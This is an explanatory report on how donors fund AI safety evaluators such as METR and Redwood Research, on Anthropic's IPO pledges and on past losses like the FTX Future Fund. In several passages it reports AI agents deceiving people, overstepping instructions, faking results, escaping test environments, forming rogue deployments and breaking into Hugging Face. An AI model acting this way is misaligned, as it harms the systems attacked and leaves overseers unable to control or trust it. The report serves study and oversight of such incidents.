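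After a model's release, a moderation filter checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks harmful material. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Customers would complain about the wrongly blocked requests, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for a better filter. It has much less reason to pay outsiders to look for abilities or behaviour that could delay a release, so donors' money can add more there.

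### Who paid for which tools

Coefficient Giving supported both Cybench and LAB-Bench and reports that evaluators use them to test leading models before release. National AI safety institutes have adopted such tests too. This is the funder's own account, which doesn't give the number of developers that run the tests or show whether a result has ever delayed a release.

METR, the non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, is the best-documented case. It is known mainly for a chart of models' "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes the chart as an industry-wide obsession.

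METR's first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), donors committed about $38 million to Canary, a joint project with the think tank RAND, and about $17 million of that was for METR. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Charities often record the whole of a multi-year gift in the year they receive it, so the $5.4 million surplus doesn't prove that METR had more money than it could use.

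In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. Agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

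METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The warning was timely but didn't prevent the attack. Calling something more plausible also commits METR to very little, and one incident can't prove a forecast. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking into other systems for two months before anyone noticed, so the break-ins may have started around when METR published its warning.

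METR has also publicly released Hawk, the software it uses to run large numbers of tests in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it too.

Epoch AI makes both test suites and public data. Its *Funders* lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for the FrontierMath benchmark in March 2025, $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres in March 2026, and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. The last is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended over three years, so it is probably the first year's share.

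Epoch and METR built MirrorCode, a test in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents can already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Results like this are useful both to people worried about dangerous abilities and to developers who want stronger models, so some of the money for tests helps capability work as well as safety.

Companies and governments have paid for other parts of this work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes several recent commitments:

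- In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.
- In September 2026 Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, committed $5 million to safety research at universities, non-profits and small firms in the United States and Britain.
- AI Forge, a programme of two American government agencies, is offering university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects that include interpretability.

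The AI Safety Fund combines money from companies and donors, including the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Its purposes include independent, standardised tests of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now appears to be winding down.

| Tool, team or fund | Who paid | Sum | Users or recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench and LAB-Bench | Donors | Not stated | Evaluators of unreleased models |
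| METR, including Hawk | Mostly donors, with some government money | About $17 million committed in 2024 through one initiative | AI companies, governments and the public |
| Redwood Research | Donors | $36 million granted in 2025; more than $70 million recommended in 2026 | OpenAI; the UK AI Security Institute does similar research |
| Epoch AI | Mostly donors | $22.7 million listed for October 2026 | Researchers, journalists and governments |
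| AI Safety Fund | Companies and donors | Over $10 million since 2023 | Outside researchers |
| Nvidia's computing power | Company | Valued at $250 million over five years, committed | British researchers |
| Mercor's fund | Company | $5 million, committed | American and British researchers |
| AI Forge | US government | About $1.5 million per award | American universities |

The largest sum in the table, $250 million, comes from a company, Nvidia, so it doesn't count as philanthropic funding. Nvidia is offering chips it makes itself, and providing them may cost it much less than that.

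### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. OpenAI then brought in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On 26 August they published their findings and OpenAI published its own report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

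The outside investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not the one or two people had believed, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 38, though OpenAI's covers a longer period. Both came out on the same day, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have disclosed if nobody else had been writing about the incident.

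The investigation's direct cost was small, about $220,000 if all three researchers each cost $600,000 a year and worked on nothing else from the end of the attack on 13 July until publication. But OpenAI could bring them in at short notice only because donors had spent years funding organisations where such people could work. That spending is the real cost of the investigation, and most of it would look wasted in a year without an incident.

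Redwood depends heavily on one donor for this. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. The more recent recommendation of over $70 million covers the next two years. It may partly replace the November grant rather than add to it, so the sum of the two could overstate what Redwood will receive.

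Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public grants database omits the newer Redwood grant, the $160 million for Resolution and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total more than $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund had listed for 2026 by then.

Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. He runs the organisation that pays for Redwood, so this view is to be expected. OpenAI could have hired a commercial security firm for the investigation, which might have traced the break-in just as well. But the firm would have been working for the company it was investigating, and few such firms have spent years studying why AI agents disobey instructions. Berger is probably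 right that the work of explaining the agents' disobedience needed donors.

The donors may also have conflicts of interest. Smith told Berger that some people think of Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation", because Anthropic's executives favour it, and Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival. Berger denied that Coefficient Giving has the same stake in the companies' disputes. METR has a stricter rule than most and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. Its website now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff, so the two organisations are less of a check on each other than readers might expect from their separate names.

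### What the companies let outsiders see

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited the researchers' time in its San Francisco offices. They spent six days there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to The Indian Express, OpenAI limited them to the single week of the attack. Their report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which is longer but still far short of two months.

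This left the researchers with more material than they could read. Three people would need almost ten weeks to spend one minute on each of 70,000 messages and files. The researchers used AI models to help, but Wijk told The Indian Express that the models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. Extra staff would have helped, but only if OpenAI had given them access.

METR and Redwood carried out a second review for OpenAI that summer, of the system it uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its working safeguards. The evaluators had more access to the company than in the first review, but could share less with the public.

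| Project | Access | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, published May 2026 | The most capable internal models at four companies, and some private information | A full report |
| Hugging Face investigation, July and August 2026 | Three researchers, six days on site | A 91-page report, with a statement that OpenAI made no other redactions important to its conclusions |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One researcher from each group, with internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary; OpenAI kept the full 61-page report |

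In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood also gave up the right to disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed from the public summary. They said they expected more openness next time. AI companies reasonably fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and some details of security flaws would help attackers, but neither reason justifies hiding the number of serious faults.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will twice assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI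 has promised each evaluator some of the internal resources its own researchers use.

The agreements came after the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord, and in the same week that California sued OpenAI over its safety record. This suggests that political pressure did more than donors' money to bring them about. But donors had helped ensure that there were qualified people to carry them out. Apollo, for instance, has received grants from the foundation of the German technology investor Jan Beckers.

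Under the agreements, donors' money may also benefit AI companies. METR has never accepted payment from AI companies, so if it keeps to that policy, donors will pay for its work at OpenAI. That work helps OpenAI meet its commitments under the accord. Donor funding protects METR's independence, but it also means that charity is paying for an inspection that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford. A public levy on AI companies would make them pay for the inspections while keeping METR independent.

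Tallinn is trying another way to gain access to the companies through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI companies check one another under independent supervision. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more if other funders contribute twice that additional amount. Even $20 million is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the prize is unlikely to persuade a company that doesn't want inspectors. It could still pay for the inspections if companies agree to them for other reasons.

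Researchers who study harms to ordinary users have even less access. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside studies of AI safety and well-being, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) compares the offer with the median project grant from America's National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024. OpenAI's whole offer would pay for about three such projects.

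Matias and Epps object even more to OpenAI withholding its records of how people use its products. They argue that underfunded studies without these records will be inconclusive, and that the company can then cite the uncertainty in its defence. A donor could easily replace the $2 million but could not supply the records.

### Computing power, pay and upkeep

Testing gets more expensive as models improve, because easy tests don't distinguish between strong models. A hypothetical suite of 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each and $30 of computing per attempt, would cost $30,000 to run on one model and $600,000 to run on 20. If stronger models need tasks ten times as long, and the cost rises in proportion, testing 20 models would cost $6 million, nearly three-quarters of METR's total spending in 2024.

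Comparing models with people also means paying skilled people to do the tasks and record how long they take. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, that task costs $12,000, and 100 such tasks cost $1.2 million. METR has already published notes on a simulation of working with models that can handle 200-hour tasks.

Donors have begun to pay for computing. In July 2026 Epoch received $600,000 from Coefficient Giving solely for this purpose. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. Mercor's $5 million can also be spent on fees for using companies' models. In such cases, some of the money meant for checking AI companies becomes their revenue.

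METR avoids much of this cost because developers let it use their models for free. It describes the amount of free use as "significant" and says it takes no money from the companies, but free computing is worth money, and a company that disliked a report could end the free access. METR could reduce this worry by publishing what the free use would have cost at normal prices, and donors could keep enough in reserve to pay for a year of access.

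Pay is another constraint. METR's co-founder Beth Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that recruiting was the main limit on its research, and that fundraising partly limited recruiting because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. If each cost $600,000 a year, as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2023, together they would cost $15 million a year, almost twice METR's total spending in 2024. The $775,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for METR in 2026 would cover one employee at that rate for about 15 months.

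The position seemed better by June 2026, when METR thanked donors for generous support that had helped it hire excellent researchers. That is some evidence that more funding leads to more evaluators, at least at an organisation with METR's reputation.

Maintenance attracts less attention. Free software costs nothing to copy, but someone has to repair it whenever the models or the services they run on change. In September 2026, Schmidt Sciences released GlossoGen, a free platform for studying the languages that AI agents develop among themselves. Manifund notes that the release came with no new funding.

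Suppose 30 groups rely on a tool like this, and each loses two weeks a year of work from an engineer who costs $300,000 a year. Together they lose about $346,000 a year, more than it would cost to employ one full-time engineer to maintain the tool for all of them. But each group loses only about $11,500, so none of them will hire that engineer. If nobody else pays, the work falls to volunteers or doesn't get done.

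A one-year award like AI Forge's is badly suited to this problem. Three years of general support, which Epoch is getting, suits it better because the recipient can pay for repairs without promising something new. Another solution is to find customers. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a donor-funded research non-profit and is now a start-up. Sales can fund maintenance, though the company will put most of its effort into what customers want to buy.

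### Signs that more money is needed

Download counts are a poor measure of a tool's use, because one automated system can download it thousands of times. Better measures are how many developers run the current version on unreleased models, and whether any of them has ever delayed a release or added a safeguard because of a result. If most developers use a tool and its maintainers are a year behind on repairs, a donor can be fairly confident that more money would help. If hardly anyone uses it, paying for a larger version would probably be a mistake.

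METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI alone. That number is a claim in a lawsuit, and the two counts probably define an incident differently. If they are even roughly comparable, though, METR's list is missing many cases. More staff could look for them, but companies still report incidents voluntarily, so a legal duty to report might add more to the list than another grant would.

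Even a complete list couldn't tell a donor how many faults remain undiscovered. Two teams could estimate this by searching the same system separately and comparing what they found:

estimated total = (faults found by team A × faults found by team B) / faults found by both

If team A finds 20 faults and team B finds 15, with ten in common, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so only about five remain, and a third team would be a poor use of money. If they have only three in common, the estimated total is 100 and the teams have missed about 68, which would be a strong case for paying for more searches.

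The method works only if the teams choose where to look independently. If both check the obvious places first, they will find many of the same faults and underestimate how many remain. They should also count minor and serious faults separately. METR and Redwood could have tried the method in their review of OpenAI's monitoring, since each sent a researcher during the same three weeks. A company could publish the three counts without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

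Funders should also ask what happens after a fault is found. METR and Redwood hadn't checked OpenAI's repairs when they published their summary. Two researchers at $600,000 a year each could spend a week checking them for about $23,000, so money can hardly have been the obstacle. The share of serious faults that outsiders had confirmed as fixed would be a better measure of safety than the number they had found.

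The most direct measure would be a list of the tests and investigations that evaluators wanted to do but couldn't, with the reason for each, such as a lack of staff, computing power, or permission from the company. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. If most of the work on the list required that kind of access, another $10 million would help much less than a law requiring companies to grant it. If METR had permission for most of the work but lacked the engineers to do it, donors would know they had given too little.

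## Whether fortunes made from AI will close the gap

Donors who want to pay for more evaluators may soon have much more money, because the companies those evaluators study have made many of their staff rich. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which an Associated Press story carried by WFTV puts at $112 billion at the offer price. That is about 71 times what the main AI safety funders expect to award in 2026.

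The listing has already given Anthropic cash to spend on computing, while the founders' $112 billion is still a promise to give away shares. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale and use it for general purposes, including computing. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September, and nearly all its commitments are for computing and infrastructure.

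### What has been pledged, committed and paid

Anthropic's charitable money comes through three channels besides the founders' pledge. The largest is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced on 18 October, saying it would give the fund 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says the fund has received nearly 850 million shares, which would mean stockholders approved. But the Associated Press, writing after the listing, still described the 5% as a plan, so the transfer is likely but not certain.

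The fund may also grow. The board can, but doesn't have to, add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%. UA.News puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share. At that price, a fund with 7% of the company would be worth about 2.1 times as much as one with 5% at the offer price. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted in October that the company had not said whether there would be a ceiling or when the fund would start to distribute money.

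The other two channels are employees' gifts and the company's matching gifts. Anthropic matches gifts of shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, apparently at a share price of about $95. At the offer price, the pledges would be worth about $20 billion and the match about $46 billion.

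The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes some safety work. It pledged $1 billion of that for 2026, and at that rate the whole commitment would take 25 years to spend.

| Source | Sum | Status | For AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | Pledged | No stated share |
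| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $71 billion | Committed; shares reportedly transferred | No stated share |
| Anthropic employees' gifts | about $20 billion | Pledged | Each donor decides |
| Anthropic's match | about $46 billion | Committed, if employees give | Each donor decides |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, from a stake worth about $220 billion | Committed | Part of it, unspecified |
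| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 plan | $1 billion, included in the $25 billion | Pledged | Perhaps $250 million |
| Anthropic's gift to San Francisco | $50 million | Donated | None |

Excluding the gift to San Francisco, the Anthropic sums total about $249 billion at the offer price, close to 17% of the company. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, puts the share for public purposes at roughly 20%. Rounding and the new shares issued in November may explain some of the difference.

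Very little of this money has AI safety, in the narrow sense, as its stated purpose. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value. It describes the fund as a way to do other things, such as making large donations to non-profits or paying groups of people directly. The first commitment linked to the fund is Anthropic's $200 million for studying AI's economic effects.

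A smaller OpenAI programme has already caused a dispute over who benefits from such gifts. The Economist reported that the OpenAI Foundation's $50 million community fund went to groups that use OpenAI's technology, while the foundation calls the fund product-agnostic. Both could be right, since many non-profits use ChatGPT and would receive grants even if the fund ignored which products they used. The foundation could help settle the matter by publishing how many successful and unsuccessful applicants used OpenAI's products. If 80% of the successful applicants did but only 40% of the others, that would suggest the fund favoured OpenAI's users.

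Anthropic mixes charity with its product more openly. Its Claude Corps programme pays fellows to work at non-profits, and Fortune (2026) reports that each of at least 400 host organisations gets $10,000 and free credits for using Claude. These grants come to only about $4 million, but the credits could turn some hosts into customers.

### Three forecasts of yearly giving

Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. The Economist's figure is $20.5 billion, and Berger of Coefficient Giving expects about $40 billion. All three figures cover giving to every cause, so the forecasts could prove correct even if none of the money went to AI safety.

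Ransohoff's lowest figure is about $37 billion a year, or 10% of about $370 billion in assets. Her highest, $100 billion a year, would mean giving away more than a quarter of those assets annually. American charities received $617.2 billion from all donors in 2025. An extra $37 billion would be about 6% of that, which is large for one industry but not impossible for American charities as a whole to receive.

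Other causes are already competing for the money. The philosopher Peter Singer calls the money a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply more mobile phones so that it can pay more people. At least one Anthropic co-founder is due to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations connected with effective altruism, which also work on poverty and animal welfare.

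If a quarter of the new money went to AI safety, it would provide about $5.1 billion a year under The Economist's forecast and about $10 billion under Berger's. A twentieth would provide about $1 billion and $2 billion. The share that goes to AI safety therefore matters more than the difference between the forecasts, and none of the three forecasts establishes what that share will be.

### From shares to grants

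Pierre Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate what would reach AI safety after every step between owning shares and paying for research. The calculation works like a funnel:

yearly money for AI safety = assets × share the owner can sell × yearly payout × share for AI safety

His model starts with $310.7 billion, of which the OpenAI Foundation has $221.5 billion, Anthropic's founders $78.3 billion, and Anthropic's employees $10.9 billion. From 2028, the target is for the foundation and the founders to provide $6.84 billion a year for AI safety in the narrow sense. The table shows an illustrative set of percentages that would produce his results, though other combinations would fit equally well.

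| Step | Anthropic's founders | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in the model | $78.3 billion | $221.5 billion |
| If they can sell 50% | $39.2 billion | $110.8 billion |
| If they pay out 20% and 10% a year | $7.8 billion | $11.1 billion |
| If 47% and 28.6% goes to AI safety | $3.68 billion | $3.17 billion |

In the model, the founders give more each year than the foundation does, even though their pool is smaller. That is possible only if they sell a larger share of their holdings, give away the proceeds faster or devote more of their giving to AI safety. If the founders and the foundation could each sell half their shares and gave away 10% of the proceeds each year, the founders would have to devote 94% of their giving to AI safety to reach $3.68 billion.

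The OpenAI Foundation plans a budget of $1 billion, which is less than half a percent of its stake. If $250 million of that goes to AI safety, the foundation will be giving the field about 0.11% of its stake, compared with 1.43% in the model. It would have to give about 13 times as much to reach its modelled contribution.

Chuzeville's model may now underestimate giving from Anthropic. He wrote in July, before the listing, and the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price. With his other assumptions unchanged, the founders' contribution would rise from $3.68 billion to about $5.3 billion a year. Employees' gifts and the match total about $66 billion, six times the pool he assigned to employees, and his $6.84 billion figure doesn't include that pool.

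The last constraint is how much money the field can use. Chuzeville estimates that it could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028 and could not use the full $6.84 billion until 2033. About $20 billion would have to wait or go elsewhere in the meantime. His 2028 figure is almost certainly too low for AI safety as the main funders define it, since they expect to award nearly $1.6 billion in 2026. He started from a narrower total of $0.22 billion for 2025, less than half of the $548 million those funders awarded. Applying his growth rate to their total would give about $2.3 billion in 2028.

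The funnel multiplies its percentages together, so modest disagreements about each one produce very different answers. If the founders could sell 20% of their $112 billion, paid out 5% of the proceeds a year and gave 20% of that to AI safety, the field would get $224 million a year. If those percentages were 80%, 20% and 60%, it would get nearly $11 billion a year. Chuzeville rightly calls his model a scenario, not a forecast.

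### What could delay or shrink the gifts

The first delay comes from lock-ups, agreements that stop insiders from selling immediately after a listing. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, Mint reports. They can sell the rest only through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. An employee with 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, could have sold 10,000 in November. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring.

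Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a longer schedule from the prospectus. Up to 1.6 billion shares could become eligible for sale in the first 76 days. A single release of up to 3 billion shares, about three times the size of the public offering, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or in mid-May, whichever is earlier. Donors who wait for that release may have to sell alongside thousands of colleagues, at a lower price.

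Once donors can give, they may put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no legal deadline for passing money on to charities. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy. If employees put $20 billion into such accounts, charities would get $1 billion a year at a 5% annual payout rate, or $4 billion at 20%. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects AI workers to give more quickly than earlier generations did, but his company sells the accounts. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, agrees that AI wealth carries unusual urgency, but notes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

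The shares could also lose much of their value before anyone sells them. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed the second day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The value of the founders' pledge fell from about $150 billion to $119 billion. That paper loss of $31 billion is about 20 times what the main funders expect to award for AI safety in all of 2026.

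Donors normally protect against losses by owning many different assets, but the new fortunes will tend to rise and fall together. If investors lost faith in AI, Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation would all have less to give. The industry's capital expenditure would probably fall too, so the ratio between its spending and giving might not get worse, but researchers with half-finished projects would still need to be paid. A serious AI accident could also make share prices fall, which would reduce the money for safety work just as more people wanted it done.

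### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has lost an expected fortune before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran it with a handful of staff. They invited applications from anyone and gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets to make grants of their own. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million across all its causes.

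In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Binance, a rival exchange, announced it would sell its holding of the token. The price fell and customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX couldn't pay them all because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

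Some grantees never got money they had been counting on. Others got theirs but then faced claims from the bankruptcy estate, which was trying to repay FTX's customers and other creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million. People who had left jobs to start projects now had to compete for less money. Open Philanthropy, which had also lost assets as share prices fell that year, raised its standard for new grants.

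FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors, well before the listing made such holdings far more valuable.

For grantees, Anthropic differs from FTX in several ways. Anthropic earns large revenues from a product and must now publish audited accounts. It doesn't hold customers' deposits that someone could secretly spend. If its shares halved in value, later gifts would shrink, but charities wouldn't normally have to return what they had already received. The money also belongs to thousands of people and a foundation, whereas FTX's giving depended on one man and his close associates.

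In 2022 people made plans around wealth that existed mainly as the price of volatile assets, and charities could do the same with Anthropic's shares. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and a charity that hires staff because of it takes a risk. Donors could remove that risk by selling their shares before promising the money. They could also pay multi-year grants in full at the start, because a group with three years of salaries in the bank could survive a crash that would close one still waiting for its second instalment.

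### Paying for scrutiny of one's own company

If an independent evaluator published evidence of a serious fault in Claude and Anthropic's shares fell by 5%, the founders' pledged gift would lose $5.6 billion in value, more than three times what the main funders expect to award for AI safety in 2026. If those shares funded the evaluator, its report would reduce the money available for its next grant.

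Donors' sincere beliefs could also bias their giving. People who joined Anthropic mostly think that a careful company can build advanced AI and make it safe. They are likely to fund technical research that might prove them right, and less likely to fund campaigns to stop AI development altogether. Anthropic has said that none of the Public Benefit Fund's equity will go to lobbying or political giving. That restriction prevents one kind of undue influence, but it also excludes groups that lobby for stricter laws on AI companies.

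The fund's structure gives outsiders little reassurance so far. It is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving. Such a company has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year or to publish its grants. According to Zinner, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint their own successors, chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust makes the board somewhat independent of the founders, but not of Anthropic. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors.

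People who welcome the money reply that it will come from many donors who disagree with one another. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The pledges of these roughly 2,650 people average about $7.6 million each at the offer price. Even a few of them could keep a small watchdog going after a larger donor dropped it. Berger says he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

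This would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but thousands of donors who own shares in the same company still have a common interest. Seven founders account for about 45% of the Anthropic money listed above. New donors often need help choosing grants, and Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than contacts with Anthropic employees. If most of the 2,650 use the same few advisers, their grants could be similar.

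An arm's-length fund would deal with more of the problem. A donor would irrevocably give shares to a fund whose trustees had no ties to AI companies, and the trustees would sell the shares at once. The fund would then lose no money if a report damaged Anthropic, and the donor would have no say over who received a grant to investigate the company. Moskovitz and Tuna have done part of this. A spokesperson said that they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. But they haven't named the non-profit, so outsiders can't check who controls it or whether it still holds the shares.

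Some evaluators will refuse the new money however it is structured. METR's donation policy, for example, rules out direct support from Anthropic's staff. Those staff could help indirectly by taking over grants that donors with no stake in AI now make for theoretical research or poverty relief, so that those donors could give more to METR. This works only if the other donors have enough money and choose to give it to METR. METR's budget is small enough that one or two billionaires whose wealth came from another industry could pay for even a tenfold expansion.

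### Payments to look for by the end of 2027

Giving has to grow quickly just to keep pace. If the large cloud companies' capital expenditure reaches $1,163 billion in 2027, the top of Bank of America's forecast, donors would need to pay about $2.4 billion that year to keep the ratio near the 475 to 1 expected for 2026, and about $4.9 billion to halve it. One way to reach the higher figure would be:

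| Payer | Payments for AI safety in 2027 | Share of the money pledged or held |
|---|---|---|
| Existing main funders, at their expected 2026 level | $1.6 billion | n/a |
| Anthropic's founders | $1.5 billion | 1.3% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1.0 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's employees, with the match | $0.8 billion | 1.2% |

These are small fractions, so the donors have enough money. But the OpenAI Foundation would have to give the field about four times what it might give in 2026. The founders would have to turn a general pledge into named grants within a year of the listing, and lock-ups leave them and their employees only part of 2027 to do so.

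Only grants that reach organisations working on AI risk education and safety tools should count towards closing the gap, not transfers of shares into donor-advised funds. The Public Benefit Fund's first grant to an independent safety group would be worth noting at any size, because Anthropic has so far described safety research as work the company would do itself.

Who receives the money matters as well as the total. At least some of it should reach groups that investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, through funds that no longer own shares in either company. Published grant agreements could show whether the donor can see a report before publication or end a grant early. If the new donors announce another $50 billion in pledges by the end of 2027 but safety groups receive only $2 billion that year, the ratio would be about 580 to 1 on Bank of America's forecast, and the gap would have widened.
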